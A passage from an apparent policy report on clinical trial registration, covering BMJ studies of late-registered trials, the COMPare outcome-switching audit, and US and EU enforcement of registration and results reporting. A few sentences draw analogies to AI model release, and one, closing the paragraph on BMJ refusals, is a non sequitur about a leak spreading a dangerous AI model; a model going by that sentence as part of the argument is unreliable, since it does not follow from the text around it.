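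University researchers rushed to register trials in 2005, but they were later more likely than companies to miss the deadline. In the Swiss data, companies registered 86 percent of their trials before enrolling anyone, while academic investigators registered 62 percent of theirs. Companies have staff whose job is to meet such requirements, and many of their trials fall under laws as well as the editors' rule. An academic team may have nobody who has registered a trial before. When Mongin and colleagues surveyed rheumatology investigators who had registered late, the most common reason was lack of knowledge, although only 42 of the 365 people they contacted took part.

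### What happened to trials that The BMJ turned away

Studies of published trials cannot show what happens when a journal enforces the rule, because the journal does not publish the papers it refuses. The BMJ helped to found the ICMJE, and BMJ's *Trial registration* commits the journal to the committee's rule. The journal has twice opened its submission records to researchers, who then looked for the refused papers elsewhere.

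Loder, Loder and Cook (2018), in *Characteristics and publication fate of unregistered and retrospectively registered clinical trials*, used a list of trials with suspected registration problems that Elizabeth Loder, The BMJ's head of research, had kept since June 2013. By June 2017 her colleagues had flagged 123 trials. Of these, 110 were registered late, nine were unregistered, three were in a registry that did not qualify, and one turned out to be in order. Only seven had any industry funding.

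Loder and her co-authors searched for the 70 papers that The BMJ had rejected for registration problems by the end of 2015. They found that 67, or 96 percent, had since been published. The BMJ itself had published one after the authors appealed, and another journal had published one and then withdrawn it. Only two of the published papers mentioned the registration problem. In several, the authors had changed the enrolment date they had given The BMJ. In another, they had dropped the registration number and called the work an "implementation-effectiveness study" instead of a trial.

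Researchers had offered an explanation for 40 of the 123 papers. Most often they believed that a trial did not need registering if it randomised health professionals instead of patients. Others had confused registration with ethics approval, relied on a colleague who hadn't done it or failed to press the "submit" button. One team wrote that they did not know what retrospective meant, but "it surely does not apply to us". Most of this looks like ignorance and disorganisation, although people with something to hide would presumably offer the same explanations.

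The later study, *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026), covers submissions from 2019 to 2023. Editors had flagged 287 trials, of which 239 were confirmed to have broken the rule. The study compares these with 239 properly registered trials drawn at random from submissions in the same years. Trials with no declared funding were the most likely to have broken the rule. After adjustment for other differences, the odds for trials with non-profit funding were about a fifth of those for trials with no declared funding.

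Blanco and colleagues then traced the 176 improperly registered trials from 2019 to 2021, leaving out newer ones that might not have been published yet. Investigators had registered 146 of the 176 (83 percent) late. The median delay was 193 days, and a quarter of the delays exceeded 538 days. Only one in ten delays was shorter than 20 days, so confusion over the 21 days that US law allows cannot explain many of the late registrations.

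Other journals, and in one case The BMJ, eventually published 155 of the 176 trials (88 percent). The median time from submission to The BMJ to publication was 12 months. Of the 155 papers, 96 (62 percent) appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 (15 percent) disclosed that the trial had not been registered properly. Another ten gave the dates of registration and enrolment, from which an alert reader could have worked it out. The remaining 121 did neither.

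Since 2021 The BMJ's submission form has also asked authors whether their trial was prospectively registered. Of the 72 late-registered trials whose authors answered this optional question, 60 were wrongly reported as prospectively registered. Some authors may have lied to avoid rejection. But the form did not define prospective registration, and Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors may have misunderstood the term or thought that ethics approval was enough. A journal that relied on its authors' word would have missed most of these trials, and many editors told Wager and Williams that they did rely on it.

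The BMJ studies cover only trials that editors noticed and flagged, so they cannot show how common late registration is among all submissions, to The BMJ or any other journal. The even split in the later study doesn't show this either, because the researchers chose 239 trials of each kind. They also did not trace properly registered trials that The BMJ rejected for other reasons, so it is unclear whether breaking the rule lost researchers more than their chance at The BMJ. It did if those other trials were published at a higher rate than 88 percent, or in less than about 12 months.

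The studies also do not show that the later journals knowingly broke their own policies. Some editors may have seen altered dates, believed a false answer, or been more lenient during the pandemic. Nobody can tell from these data which investigators registered on time because they feared rejection, the people the rule was meant to influence.

Even so, The BMJ's refusals kept few trials out of the literature. Authors who broke the rule usually published in a respectable journal instead of a leading one. A rule with such gaps still does some good for registration, because every trial registered in time is a gain, but a single leak could be enough to spread a dangerous AI model.

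### A sound trial refused

Some editors accept late-registered trials because they think refusal is wrong, not because they are careless or afraid of rivals. A case that one editor brought to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on difficult decisions, shows the problem. The editor's group of journals had applied the rule strictly and turned away about 20 trials in roughly a year. One was a large trial of cancer screening. It suggested a benefit from an approach that was not in routine use, on a question with little published evidence, and the editors thought the results might save lives. They considered the methods probably sound and did not suspect selective reporting. They rejected the paper only because the investigators had registered the trial some months after enrolment began.

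Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration: internal conflict?*, argued that the rule contradicts itself. An editor who refuses an unregistered trial helps hide it. But if the editor lets the authors register late and then publishes the trial, other investigators will learn that they can wait for their results and register only the trials that turn out well.

COPE's forum of editors advised judging each paper separately. It said that registration "has little bearing on the quality or ethics of the study" and that authors could publish in one of the many journals that did not require it. It also recognised that a strict policy should encourage registration, and that editors had to weigh this against losing valuable information.

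BioMed Central's *Retrospectively registered trials* (2016) argues for leniency. People who volunteer for a trial accept risks because they believe the findings will help others. If journals refuse the paper, the volunteers have taken those risks for little, and future patients lose the information. Investigators may not have known that they had to register. It is also hard for editors to decide how late is too late, since registering a month into recruitment is much less suspicious than registering after analysing the data. BioMed Central therefore kept accepting trials that were registered late but began requiring the words "retrospectively registered" at the end of the abstract.

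*The persistent problem of unregistered clinical trials* (Loder, 2017) argued that journals should refuse to publish unregistered trials. Loder criticised COPE's "soft line" for suggesting that "no one really means it" when journals require registration. She compared unregistered trials to operations on the wrong part of the body, which hospitals treat as events that should never happen. She pointed out that refusing a paper need not keep the results from the public, because investigators can post them on ClinicalTrials.gov or a sponsor's website. She also thought a team that could not manage to register a trial might have overlooked other important details.

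The screening case also gives a reason for strictness. The editors felt confident that the investigators had not reported selectively, but the trial lacked the best public evidence of that, a registry entry dated before enrolment. If editors make exceptions whenever authors seem honest, they are back to trusting authors, which registration was supposed to make unnecessary.

Habibzadeh's objection is serious, but it does not make the rule self-defeating. Many penalties do some harm in individual cases and are worthwhile if they change enough behaviour elsewhere. Nobody measured how many investigators registered on time after hearing of a colleague's rejection, so it is unknown whether refusals had this effect. The BMJ's records suggest that both sides overstated the stakes of a single refusal. Other journals published most of the refused trials, so medicine rarely lost the results and the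 penalty Loder wanted to preserve was fairly mild. The conflict would be much sharper if every journal enforced the rule, because posting results in a registry would then be the only way to make many sound trials public.

Publishing late trials with a clear label seems a sensible compromise for cases like the screening trial, and ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* allows something close to it. It says that exceptions should be rare, and that when editors make one, the authors should report when they registered and why they were late, and the editors should publish their reason for allowing it. This works only if journals follow it, and the two BMJ studies found that most published papers gave no such explanation. A label may also be too light a penalty to change behaviour. Harriman and Patel found that 67 percent of the trials in BioMed Central's journals were registered late, and acknowledged that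 the journals' willingness to accept such trials might have attracted them.

The journals in the COPE case kept their policy. Their editors later reported that they were "very sadly" still rejecting trials and sending the authors to ClinicalTrials.gov to deposit their results.

### No check on journals that claimed to follow

The ICMJE had no way of making other journals apply the rule, and it still has fewer than 20 member journals. For years its website also listed journals that said they followed its recommendations, and by 2018 there were more than 2,900 of them, according to Gopal and colleagues. The ICMJE added journals to the list on request and did not certify them. Blanco and colleagues note that it has no mechanism for checking whether they follow the recommendations.

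In April 2025 the committee stopped maintaining the list. ICMJE (2025) explained that many listed journals did not follow the recommendations, that it could not verify the list, and that predatory publishing was growing. Predatory journals charge authors fees but provide little or none of the review they promise, and being listed could make them look respectable.

Ending the list removed a misleading sign of compliance, but it did not make any journal stricter. Journals can still say on their own websites that they follow the recommendations. Outsiders now find it harder to check whether journals do what they claim. Blanco and colleagues used the old list to identify journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE, so nobody can repeat their count in the same way for newer trials.

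Blanco and colleagues want journals to print the exact dates of registration and first enrolment in every abstract, with a link to the registry entry, and to have editors rather than reviewers check the dates. This would take little effort, and readers could catch what editors missed. But authors could still alter a date, and editors and readers would still discover late registration only after the trial was over.

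Several of the researchers who documented these failures therefore want bodies other than journals to help enforce registration. Harriman and Patel call on research institutions and funders to do so. Loder suggested that funders withhold part of their payment, and ethics committees their final approval, until a trial is registered. In a survey by Mongin and colleagues, investigators who had registered trials late favoured tying registration to ethics approval. An ethics committee reviews a trial before it enrols anyone, when the investigators can still register on time.

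## Whether anyone checked what was registered

Investigators can register a trial on time and still mislead readers about it. A registry entry doesn't constrain them unless someone compares it with the published paper, and a high registration rate doesn't show that anyone has made that comparison.

### How switching outcomes misleads

Suppose a drug does nothing, and investigators test it on 20 outcomes, such as pain, sleep and days off work. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Each outcome therefore has about a 1 in 20 chance of looking significant, and on average one of the 20 will. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the investigators then report only the one outcome that came out well, the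 drug will look effective. A reader who knew about all 20 would expect one such result and give it little weight.

If the registry entry lists pain at 12 weeks as the primary outcome and the paper reports sleep at 4 weeks instead, anyone who looks at both can see the change. There may be a good reason for it. The CONSORT checklist allows investigators to change outcomes after a trial has started as long as they report and explain the change in the paper, and it counts as outcome switching only if they don't.

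### The COMPare project

In late 2015 a team based in Oxford checked how well five leading journals policed outcome switching. CONSORT listed all five as endorsing journals, and four had signed the 2004 editorial announcing the registration rule. The team took every trial the journals published between 19 October and 30 November, 67 in all (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). For each trial they looked for a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, dated before the trial began. If they couldn't find one, they used the registry entry as it stood before the start. They then searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome, and for new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

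All but nine of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. Authors had correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying so. For each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, the team sent the journal a letter that met its deadline and word limit, then waited a year to see what it would print.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
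|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 (all online, 2 also in print) |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The BMJ and Annals figures come from very few trials. The New England Journal did best on primary outcomes, although its papers correctly reported fewer than half of their planned secondary outcomes.

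The choice of outcome measure mattered in an Annals trial of moderate drinking in people with type 2 diabetes. According to *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching* (Goldacre, 2016), the investigators registered the primary outcome as "glycaemic control" (control of blood sugar) without saying how they would measure it. The paper presented two primary outcomes, fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, and both showed a statistically significant effect. It listed HbA1c, which the COMPare team thought was the most natural reading of the registered phrase, as a secondary outcome, and that showed no significant effect. The Annals editors replied that the investigators had just interpreted the phrase differently. The registry entry was too vague for anyone outside the trial to tell whether the investigators chose the measures before or after seeing the results.

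### How the editors replied

The BMJ published both letters online immediately and issued a formal correction for one of the two trials. The Lancet printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days, usually with a reply from the trial's authors. Its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been correctly reported, even when the team asked.

The New England Journal rejected all 20 letters. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published the emails, in which a deputy editor, Dan Longo, wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". He said the journal had too little space to report every secondary outcome. In later, identical replies, the journal said it had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that called for a correction. JAMA rejected all 11 letters it received, calling them repetitive and vague. The team put more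 detail into the later ones, but JAMA still published none. It also suggested that registry errors were more a matter for the people who ran the registry.

Annals published an unsigned critique of COMPare and, under four of the five letters, warned readers not to treat the project's assessments as an accurate measure of a trial's quality. After that, no Annals trial author answered the team's points about outcomes. The editors later said they had not meant to discourage replies.

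The trial investigators were no more willing to admit a problem. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that 20 teams of investigators replied in print or online, and only eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three said they should have updated the registry entry to match what they eventually reported, a change that would have made the switch harder to see.

### Were the editors right?

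Editors at Annals reasonably argued that plans made at the start of a trial are sometimes wrong, and that editors may ask authors to improve on them. They wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". But COMPare had counted any declared change as correct reporting, so authors could have met its standard by explaining the change in a sentence. Readers have even more reason to be told about a new outcome when editors asked for it.

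Annals also distrusted the registries, saying that initial entries were often "outdated, vague or erroneous" and that it relied mainly on protocols. The diabetes trial shows that entries can be vague. But COMPare also preferred protocols, and it found one dated before the trial began for only 29 of the 67 trials. It found none for the five in Annals, so outsiders could not repeat the editors' checks. The complaint about outdated entries misses the purpose of registration, which is to record what investigators planned before they had results.

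Investigators who tested blood pressure drugs in a trial published in The Lancet made a better argument about timing. They said they had fixed their plan before the trial was unblinded, when nobody yet knew which patients had received which drug. Investigators who have not seen the results cannot pick out the outcome that worked, so a change at that stage is much less worrying than a later one. COMPare, following CONSORT, still required authors to declare it. In this trial, COMPare had found different outcomes registered in February and July 2015, and neither set matched the June protocol, so a reader could not easily tell which plan the investigators meant.

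COMPare found discrepancies in 58 trials, but it did not judge whether any of them misled readers. It also counted an outcome measured at several times as several outcomes. One BMJ trial, which had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, accounted for 21 of the 25 undeclared outcomes that the team found in that journal. A hepatitis C trial in the New England Journal had registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects as a primary outcome, but the paper reported it as a secondary one. Because the paper did report the outcome, and only one of 624 treated patients had stopped, the editors had some grounds for saying that this switch did not matter clinically. COMPare answered that tolerating harmless switches gives cover to authors who switch outcomes to exaggerate a result.

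The researchers behind REEACT, the trial of computerised therapy for depression that the BMJ corrected, felt unfairly treated. *Final response from the authors on the integrity of outcome reporting in the REEACT trial* points out that a separate public report on the trial had a whole chapter on changes to the protocol. That makes concealment an unlikely motive, but a doctor reading only the BMJ paper would not have learned of the changes.

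COMPare was a party to the dispute it describes, and two of its senior members had worked with the BMJ on a transparency campaign. But the team put its assessment of every outcome online, where annoyed editors and authors could look for mistakes. By the team's count, they found two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, which examined 137 trials in five leading journals, gives some independent support. It found discrepancies in the primary outcome in 18 percent of trials and in other outcomes in 64 percent.

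### Discrepancies elsewhere

Outcome switching was common from the rule's early years. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from leading journals indexed in 2008. Investigators had adequately registered only 147 (46 percent), meaning they had named a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. The registration rule itself is much stricter. Of the rest, 89 were unregistered, and the others were registered late, without a clear primary outcome, or both.

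Even among the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31 percent) had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. Mathieu's team could determine the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Changes made only for practical reasons should not favour significant results so often. But the sample is small, and the effect in the other 23 trials is unknown.

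Journals that required registration did not reliably enforce it or prevent changes to the registered outcomes. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder, 2015) examined five leading psychiatry journals that made prospective registration a condition of publication. The journals had published 181 trials that should have been registered under their own policies. Investigators had registered only 60 of them before enrolment with clear primary outcomes, and 17 of those 60 papers reported primary outcomes that differed from the registered ones.

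The other 43 papers matched their current registry entries, but investigators can edit an entry at any time. Most registries keep the old versions, and when Scott and her colleagues checked them, they found that investigators had changed the primary outcomes or their timing in 17 of the 43 after the trial began, in one case after submitting the paper. That left 26 of the original 181 trials, or 14 percent, with prospective registration and no changes. Investigators may have had good reasons for some of the edits, but an editor who compared a paper only with the latest entry would have missed all of them. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for open reporting of trials, describes a later study in which 14 percent of trials had hidden changes of this kind, and published papers disclosed only 1 percent of discrepancies.

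Registering on time doesn't seem to make investigators keep to their plans. Gopal and colleagues, who studied specialist journals, found that 26 percent of registered trials reported different primary outcomes from those first registered, and that mismatches were about as common among trials registered on time as among late ones. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect Size Between Trial Registration and Publication* (2019) reports a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials with clear registered outcomes, or 33 percent. The studies define discrepancies differently, so their similar percentages don't show whether practice improved or worsened over the decade.

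Recent evidence is limited but no more encouraging. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy following total knee arthroplasty* (2026) reviewed 94 trials and found that investigators had prospectively registered only 13. In four of those 13, investigators registered a single primary outcome, left it unchanged, and reported it as the only primary outcome. The registered trials were better reported in other ways. For example, investigators explained how they had chosen the number of participants in 92 percent of prospectively registered trials, compared with 48 percent of unregistered ones. Registration may have encouraged this, or more careful investigators may be more likely to register.

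### Did registration change the results?

If registration stops investigators from choosing their best outcome after seeing the results, fewer trials should report success. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8 percent) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

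Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so stronger comparison treatments do not explain the drop. Selective publication is also unlikely to explain it, because trials this large are usually published whatever they find. The most suggestive evidence that registration was responsible is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Had no primary outcome been declared, the investigators might have presented those results as the main finding.

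But ordinary heart care also improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute became much more involved in designing and running the trials. The paper's list of trials suggests a further explanation, that most later trials measured outcomes that are harder for a treatment to change. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the condition of an artery. Only four of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of this kind, and most of the others counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. Very large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120.

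The dates fit poorly with the journals' rule as the cause of the change. Thirteen of the 25 later trials were published before 2005, when the rule took effect. Eighteen received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many had probably enrolled patients before their investigators could register them. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change. Their study is weak evidence that declaring outcomes in advance matters, and hardly any evidence about the journals' rule.

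A newer comparison can't settle the question either. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) looked at fertility trials in four leading medical journals. The share without a significant primary result rose from 60 percent (three of five trials) in 2010–2015 to 75 percent (nine of 12) in 2021–2025, but there were few trials in either period, and the later ones were also larger.

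### Checking from outside

Longo told the COMPare team that "any interested reader" could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry, meaning that their letters added nothing. The comparison is possible, but no practising doctor will spend up to seven hours checking each paper, and most readers assume that a leading journal has already done it. A handful of academics and medical students did check, and found discrepancies that well-staffed journals had missed or let through. They could do this without the journals' permission because investigators had left a public, dated record that they could not quietly erase. A similar record of what AI developers had undertaken to withhold would let outsiders compare it with what the developers later released.

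Where the record was private, outsiders had to take authors and editors at their word. One Annals paper stated that the trial's protocol was available on request. When the COMPare team asked the lead author for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. Annals corrected the statement after the team complained. According to COMPare, the journal began requiring authors to submit a protocol with dated amendments in April 2016, and planned to publish it with each trial. Annals said it had planned the change before the dispute.

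Journals could do this checking more easily than outsiders can. COMPare had to be nearly certain of a discrepancy before writing a letter, but an editor who suspects one can just ask the authors. *Discrepancy review* (2022) reports a test of this at two journals, where reviewers assigned solely to this task compared 21 manuscripts with their registrations before publication. Authors dealt with most of the points the reviewers raised, and neither they nor the editors opposed a larger trial.

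## Laws that require trial registration

The United States made registration a legal duty for some trials seven years before the editors announced their rule. Congress passed a much broader law, with fines, in 2007, and other governments have their own rules. These laws may therefore have caused some of the growth in registration that people credit to the editors.

### The 1997 act

Section 113 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 (FDAMA), the law that led to ClinicalTrials.gov, required sponsors to register trials that tested whether a drug worked against a serious or life-threatening disease. The requirement covered only trials run under an investigational new drug application, which a sponsor files to get the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug on people.

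Many companies did not comply. An FDA check covering May to July 2004, just before the editors' announcement, found that companies had registered only 66 percent of their required trials, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had registered 95 percent of the required trials it funded, partly because NIH staff usually made the entries themselves (Zarin and Keselman, 2007, *Registering a Clinical Trial in ClinicalTrials.gov*).

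People who had used the registry told Zarin and Keselman that an entry took 10 to 20 minutes, so the effort can't have been what deterred companies. Companies had commercial reasons to keep quiet about products in development, and they risked little by doing so. The FDA could not fine sponsors for failing to register trials until Congress gave it that power in 2007. Outsiders could not easily shame them either, because the FDA treats applications to test new drugs as confidential, and nobody outside the agency could be sure which unregistered trials broke the law.

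The editors did not have to look for offenders, because authors who wanted to publish came to them. The editors' rule also covered far more research than the act, which left out surgery, devices, behavioural treatments and drugs for milder conditions. Many trials would have stayed off the registry even if every company had obeyed the act.

The act had applied to many cancer drug trials for years, because cancer is a serious disease. Richard Manrow of the National Cancer Institute said that the number of cancer trials submitted for registration rose about tenfold between April and September 2005. Some of these trials took place abroad or did not involve new drugs, so not all of their investigators had been breaking the law. But after eight years of a legal duty to register, a lot of cancer research was evidently still unregistered.

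The 1997 act still helped the editors a great deal, because it had provided a registry to which they could direct researchers. The registry's staff then broadened its entry rules to fit the editors' criteria, according to NLM's *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (2005).

### The 2007 act

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) dropped the restriction to serious diseases. It covers most trials with a link to the United States, such as an American trial site, that test drugs, vaccines and other biological products, or medical devices. It also requires sponsors to post a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, a duty the editors had never imposed.

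For a decade people disagreed about which trials the act covered. The Department of Health and Human Services settled most of this with a regulation known as the Final Rule, which took effect on 18 January 2017. The rule extended the reporting of results to trials of products that the FDA had not approved, according to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of US academic organisations. Sponsors must also state the specific measure and time point for each primary and secondary outcome, the kind of detail that many companies left out in 2005.

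| | Journals' rule | 2007 act with the Final Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | Any, including surgery and behavioural treatments | Drugs, biological products and devices that the FDA regulates |
| Early studies | Phase 1 trials included since July 2008 | Phase 1 trials and device feasibility studies exempt |
| Countries | All | Trials with a US link |
| Deadline to register | When the first participant enrols | 21 days after the first participant enrols |
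| Results | No duty to post them | Within a year, with some extensions |
| Who must act | Authors who want to publish | The sponsor, or an investigator it names |
| Penalty | Member journals refuse the paper | Up to $10,000 per proceeding, then up to $10,000 a day |

A sponsor has 30 days after a formal notice to correct a violation, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor that did nothing for a year could in theory owe more than $3 million in daily fines.

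Most research falls outside the act. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15 percent of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to come under the act's requirements. The act covers even less of the research by investigators abroad. US law required results from only 0.2 percent of the trials by thirty British universities that were due to have results on ClinicalTrials.gov in October 2020, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The NIH has narrowed the gap in the United States by requiring registration and results for every trial it funds, under a policy that took effect on the same day as the Final Rule.

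### Sponsors register but often don't report

DeVito and Goldacre (2021), in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, downloaded the whole registry on 18 January 2021 and identified 27,645 trials that the act covered. Sponsors had registered 88 percent of them within 21 days of the first enrolment. Of the 8,863 trials whose results were due, sponsors had submitted results for 68.8 percent, and on time for only 39.5 percent. The registration figure somewhat overstates compliance, because the download would not include trials that were never registered.

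On-time reporting was not improving either. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020), an earlier study by the same group, covered the first 4,209 trials due to report under the Final Rule. By September 2019 sponsors had reported 40.9 percent of them on time, a share that had been flat since July 2018. Companies did better than universities, and the US government did worst, reporting on time for 31.4 percent of the trials it sponsored.

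These figures are still better than those from before the Final Rule. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012, and found that sponsors had reported results for 13.4 percent of them within a year of completion. But many of those trials turned out to be exempt, including perhaps 45 percent of the industry-funded ones, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

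Sponsors obey the act's requirement to register trials much better than its requirement to report results, although the same agency can impose the same fines for both. This is partly because writing up results takes far more work than filling in a form, and by then the team may have moved on. But journals may also reject a paper if its trial wasn't registered, whereas the editors' rule carries no penalty for leaving results off the registry. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two lawyers who advise sponsors say their clients tend to think about publishing in a journal rather than about the separate legal requirement to report results. The difference in compliance is decent evidence that the editors' rule still matters where a law also requires registration.

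### Warnings but no fines

When the FDA suspects a violation, it first sends the sponsor a preliminary letter. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine. The FDA sent its first notice to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the act. Acceleron had not responded to an earlier communication but filed its results within a day of the notice, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*. A notice three months later concerned a rosacea trial with a planned enrolment of 36. The company had not answered the FDA's preliminary letter for nine months.

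From 2013 to April 2026, the FDA sent 232 preliminary letters and eight formal notices (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In July 2026, the FDA's public *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties still listed no fine against any of the eight sponsors.

The agency has defended this record. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, asked it to send at least 250 preliminary letters a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices. FDA (2024) refused both requests. It said its staff have to read confidential documents to confirm that the act covers a particular trial. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the violation, if necessary at a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the sponsor can then appeal twice. The FDA would rather spend its limited staff time where it most benefits public health, and it regards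 the preliminary letters as very effective. Sponsors had resolved all five notices it had issued by December 2023.

Acceleron's quick response supports the FDA's view that a warning is often enough. A late warning works for trial results because late results are still useful. It would do much less good after a developer had released a dangerous AI model, because the developer can't take back copies of the weights.

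Letters also help only with the sponsors who get one, and the backlog is far larger than the number of letters. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. Of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement, 29.6 percent had no results (FDA, 2026). The agency did not disclose which years it examined, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

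TrialsTracker, a public website that DeVito and Goldacre's group set up to monitor compliance, gives a higher figure. In April 2025 it showed results for 78 percent of 25,691 trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) describes these results as posted within a year. The 78 percent probably includes late results, because otherwise on-time reporting would have almost doubled in four years and passed the FDA's own figure for reporting at any time.

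Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think that deliberate concealment is rare and that most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. If they are right, reminders should help a good deal. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency has kept sending letters, most recently to Duchesnay and Addex in October. In a letter to Duchesnay, the FDA asked about missing results from a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

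### Europe, Helsinki and ethics committees

In the European Union, a sponsor has to apply through an official database before it can start a drug trial, and regulators publish an entry for each trial they authorise. This is harder to evade than the US system, in which a sponsor can enrol patients first and then fail to register. The EU system covers only trials of medicines.

European sponsors often report results late too. EU rules give them 12 months from the end of a trial, and *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) gave December 2016 as the final date for compliance. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that, ten years after that date, only 48 percent of results arrive by the legal deadline and the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

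The Declaration of Helsinki has called for registration since 2008 and for the reporting of results since 2013. It applies to all medical research on people, so it covers more than either body of law. It has no penalties of its own, but ethics committees can apply it before a trial begins. Still, nearly a third of the committee-approved Swiss trials that Klatte and colleagues followed were not registered in time.

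### Did the editors lead, or did the law?

The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov roughly tripled between May 2005 and the spring of 2007, before Congress passed the act that September. The editors' rule therefore did not succeed only because a law followed, although fear of legislation may have helped.

The law more plausibly explains the improvements that followed, at least among companies seeking approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared 101 trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that predated the act's requirements with 41 that were subject to them. Registration rose from 64 to 100 percent, and the posting of results rose from 10 to 100 percent. Journals published 19 of the 29 older trials without a positive result and all six of the newer ones. The samples are small. The editors' rule took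 effect during the same period and may explain some of the rise in registration, but it can't easily explain the rise in posted results, which the editors did not require.

Even these sponsors may not report promptly. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took an average of more than a year to appear. Some sponsors probably had legal extensions, which can last until two years after completion if the sponsor is seeking approval.

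The opposite argument is that Congress could pass the 2007 act because the editors had already made registration normal. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, credited the change from voluntary to mandatory registration mainly to "editorial activism" and the vigilance of academic researchers. This fits the order of events. By 2007 the largest drug companies were already registering trials, so a legal duty would have added little to their work, and the government had already opened its registry to trials of every kind.

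But this evidence is circumstantial, because the scandals that moved the editors in 2004 also alarmed politicians and could have produced both the editors' rule and the 2007 act. Congress had already legislated on registration in 1997 without prompting from the editors. Zarin and Keselman cite a 2006 Senate bill called the Enhancing Drug Safety and Innovation Act, a name that suggests its sponsors were at least as concerned about dangerous drugs as about the medical literature. The 2007 act also kept a 21-day allowance instead of adopting the editors' stricter deadline.

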